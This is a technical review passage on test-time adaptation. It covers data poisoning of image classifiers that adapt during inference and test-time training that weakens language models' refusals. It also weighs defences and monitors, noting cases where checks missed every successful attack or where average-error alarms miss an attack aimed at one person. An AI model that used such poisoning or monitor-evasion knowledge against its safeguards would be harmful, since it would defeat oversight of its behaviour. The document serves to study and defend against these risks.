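Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that these assumptions exaggerate the danger. Their attacker knows the model's initial weights but not its current ones, and can't see other users' images. They measured the average error on those images, so their results are comparable with the rise from 45 to 75 percent, not with the 92.8 percent success rate. They tested their own attacks and earlier ones that they adapted to this weaker attacker. The table gives each method's error rate, in percent, under the attack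 that worked best against it when they spread the malicious images evenly over time.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C, no attack | CIFAR-10-C, worst attack | ImageNet-C, no attack | ImageNet-C, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 43.8 | 43.8 | 82.1 | 82.1 |
| Tent | 19.7 | 73.9 | 63.5 | 78.0 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 26.8 | 61.3 | 72.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 18.3 | 63.0 | 68.8 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 19.1 | 53.4 | 59.9 |

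The first row doesn't change under attack because a fixed model handles each image separately.

Su and colleagues conclude that adaptation methods are "more robust than previously believed". This conclusion is fair for CoTTA and ROID, which lost little on CIFAR-10-C. When Su and colleagues limited the attack of Wu and colleagues to what the weaker attacker knows, it raised Tent's error on ImageNet-C by less than 4 points. But the best attack by Su and colleagues on CIFAR-10-C made Tent perform far worse than a model that never adapts. On ImageNet-C, every adapted model in the table still beat the unadapted one, even under attack.

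Average error is also a poor measure of the risk to one chosen person. These results don't show how often the weaker attacker could make the model give a particular user a particular wrong label.

### What the defences cost

One defence is to adapt to each input separately, so that one user's input can't affect another's answer. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their study for that reason, but note that these methods usually perform worse than the batched ones.

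A simple remedy for batches is to replace the average with the median. In the example with five photographs, the median stays at 3 whether the last value is 5 or 20. Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *MedBN* against an attacker who knew about the defence. With 10 percent malicious images on ImageNet-C, the success rate of targeted attacks on a model that adapts only its averages fell from 97.8 to 0.4 percent. Without any attack, using the median raised the error from 66.6 to 69.6 percent. On CIFAR-10-C, it raised the error by only 0.3 points, but with 20 percent malicious images the attack still succeeded 19 percent of the time.

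Wu and colleagues mixed the batch averages with the fixed averages from training. In an adversarially trained model, giving the fixed averages 60 percent of the weight cut the success rate of an attack with 20 malicious images to about 20 percent and reduced accuracy only slightly. With adversarial training alone, an attack using 32 malicious images still succeeded more than 70 percent of the time.

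Filtering out uncertain images helps against some attacks. In Su and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, a filter cut the error under one attack from 73.9 to 35.9 percent, but under another only from 54.1 to 46.2 percent. Park and colleagues explain that a filter can fail because the model is often very confident about malicious images. In their test, these images made up 20 percent of the batch before filtering and at least 15 percent after.

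Su and colleagues then trained the model to make consistent predictions on altered copies of each image and had it learn from a slowly moving average of its past weights. Together with the filter, these two measures reduced the error to about 20 percent under both attacks, close to Tent's error without an attack. However, the copies require extra computation, and the model adapts more slowly.

### Errors that build up without an attacker

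Persistent updates can ruin a model even if every user is honest. Tent adapts a model by lowering the entropy of its predictions, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. A model can reach the lowest possible entropy by answering "dog" with complete confidence for every photograph. The objective doesn't use the correct answers, so when the model updates on a wrong prediction, it becomes more confident in that prediction.

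Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, tested adaptation during inference on long streams of images in which one kind of damage gradually replaces another. On the hardest streams, a vision transformer's accuracy was 14.8 percent without adaptation and 1.2 percent with an adaptation method called ETA.

*RDumb* (2023) proposes restoring the original weights at fixed intervals, which raised accuracy to 23.3 percent in Lim and colleagues' test. Short-term adaptation therefore helped, and letting it continue did the harm. A full reset also discards anything useful the model has learned. Lim and colleagues instead reset the model, starting with the layers nearest the output, when its predictions become concentrated on unusually few classes. This gave 24.5 percent accuracy on the same streams, a small gain over the much simpler fixed-interval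 reset.

### Why next-word prediction doesn't preserve earlier behaviour

Language models that train during inference often use next-word prediction as their inner objective. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) let models with up to 3 billion parameters continue training on a long text as they read it, so that the weights store its contents. The loss measures only how well the model predicts this text, not how the model behaves on other inputs.

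Updating a model's weights to fit the current text can change its earlier behaviour. For example, a model might have two weights, a and b, that both start at 1. It predicts a + b for the current text, where the right value is 3. An earlier behaviour depends only on a and is correct when a = 1. The loss on the text is ½(a + b − 3)², which initially has a slope of −1 for each weight, so a gradient descent step of size 0.5 moves both weights to 1.5. The model now predicts the text perfectly, but the earlier behaviour has changed because a is no longer 1.

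Changing only b, to 2, would have predicted the text just as well and preserved the earlier behaviour. But the loss is no lower for this solution, because it is zero for every pair of weights that adds up to 3. Original training kept a at 1 because its data included examples of the earlier behaviour, which are absent during the update.

The text can therefore damage a behaviour without contradicting it. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning support this. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which training on harmless instructions sharply reduced models' refusals of harmful requests within five gradient steps. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as those whose gradients conflicted most with the safety training, which is evidence against the idea that such conflicts cause the damage. Its explanation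 is that the model still detects harmful requests internally, but no longer reliably refuses them as a result.

Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* that test-time training can also weaken trained refusals, even when the model adapts only to the user's unaltered prompt, although this had little effect on the larger models they tested.

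Models can also lose knowledge when updates persist. In *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a language model learned four sets of 500 facts in sequence and afterward retained 31 percent of its recall of the first set. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) reports that a model's performance on earlier passages gradually declined as it made more updates to its own weights. Some of this loss may be reversible. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites evidence that a model sometimes keeps the knowledge but stops applying it to the task, and that freezing the lower layers largely prevents this.

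Tandon and colleagues prepare their models for the updates. During original training, they run the updates on each text and choose starting weights that give a low loss afterwards. But this outer loss also measures only next-word prediction. In principle, developers could add a term that scores refusals after the update, so that training favors starting weights from which an update does little harm. Antonelli and colleagues call for research on safety training that accounts for such updates.

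### Limiting what may change

If only b could change in the two-weight example, the update could only reach the harmless solution. Tandon and colleagues similarly freeze the attention layers and update only the MLP layers (which process each token separately) in the last quarter of the network. Each updated block also has a second, fixed MLP as "safe" storage for what the model learned in its original training.

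These limits protect stored knowledge better than they protect behaviour. The fixed MLP keeps its knowledge, but the output also depends on the MLP that changes. *When Safety Routing Breaks* traced the loss of refusals mainly to late MLP layers, the kind that Tandon and colleagues allow to change. That finding comes from ordinary fine-tuning and may not apply to changes during inference, but it suggests that freezing most of the network isn't enough to preserve refusals.

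A penalty is a softer limit. Lim and colleagues estimate how important each weight was for earlier inputs, and add a cost for moving the important ones:

loss = (adaptation loss) + λ Σ (importance of weight) × (distance moved)²

If a has high importance in the example and b has none, the total is lowest at a = 1 and b = 2. The method depends on estimating importance from the right data, because a weight that matters only for refusing rare requests will look unimportant if the data contains no such requests.

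Another option is to mix examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), a frozen copy of the model from before the update generates these examples as questions and answers. With models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, this reduced the performance losses on earlier tasks while keeping the gains on new ones. The method suits occasional updates better than updates before every answer, because generating the extra examples and training on them take time.

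### Checking the model before and after

A provider can also compare the model's behaviour before and after an update. Antonelli and colleagues propose doing this on a private set of test cases and flagging the request if the model has become noticeably less safe. The check worked well against the basic attacks they tried, but they don't expect it to be enough on its own against attackers who know about it.

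Feng, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation or Poisoning?*, tried this kind of check on a model whose updates lasted for a whole conversation. The check missed every successful attack. Screening users' messages before the model learned from them flagged every attack before its final request, but the practical value of screening also depends on how many harmless messages it flags.

Such checks should also report each behaviour separately, because an average, such as perplexity, can hide a serious failure in one of them. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* warns that overall accuracy can conceal forgetting.

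*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) describes an alarm that continues to monitor an image classifier after its weights are updated, without needing labels for the new images. The alarm uses the model's uncertainty to calculate a lower bound on the average error so far, and goes off when this bound exceeds the original error by more than a chosen margin. Because adaptation can make a model more confident without making it more accurate, the method uses 1,000 labelled images from the original data to recalibrate the uncertainty after each update.

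Schirmer and colleagues' alarm went off within 25 steps under severe image noise and did not go off on ordinary images. It also detected a model that had started giving every image the same label. Under certain assumptions, the probability of a false alarm was at most 20 percent. For methods that adapt only the last layer, uncertainty was unreliable, so they had to use a different measure.

The alarm tracks the average error since the start, so a long period of low error can delay it. Suppose a model has an error of 10 percent for 900 batches, then jumps to 60 percent. With a margin of 5 points, the running average doesn't cross the limit until after more than 100 bad batches, even if the monitor measures the error exactly.

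Monitoring average error can also miss an attack aimed at one person. In one experiment on CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues changed the model's answer on the targeted image in more than 75 percent of trials, while reducing accuracy on the other images by only about 2 percentage points.

The most direct safeguard is to run the safety tests on adapted models. Testing each one before it answers usually takes too much computation, since a set of 500 test prompts would turn one request into 501. Developers can instead apply the update procedure to many typical and hostile inputs before release and test the resulting models. They need to read the outputs carefully, because Antonelli and colleagues found that adapted models sometimes produce broken text that an automated judge misclassifies as harmful, which inflated the measured failure rate by up to 13 percentage points.

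### What fixed weights rule out

In an Energy-Based Transformer or a deep equilibrium model, over-optimization can spoil the answer to one input, but it leaves the weights unchanged for the next user. Investigators can also reproduce the bad answer by running the search again with the same input, starting noise and number of steps. If a network keeps weight updates from one input to the next, they would also need a saved copy of the weights or a record of every input since the last reset.

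A language model's behaviour can change during a conversation even when its weights are fixed, because earlier messages influence its answers. Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to models with and without weight updates. Both groups gave some harmful answers, but the models with updates gave more.

The distinction between weights and activations isn't always sharp. The inner weights of a test-time training layer can start from the same values for every text and disappear at the end, like the hidden state of a recurrent network. Tandon and colleagues note that one simple version of such a layer is equivalent to linear attention, which people normally describe as part of a network with fixed weights. Testing a network with such a layer on whole texts also tests the layer's updates. The greater risk comes from adding updates to a model whose safety training assumed fixed weights, or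 from letting updates persist after the text that caused them.
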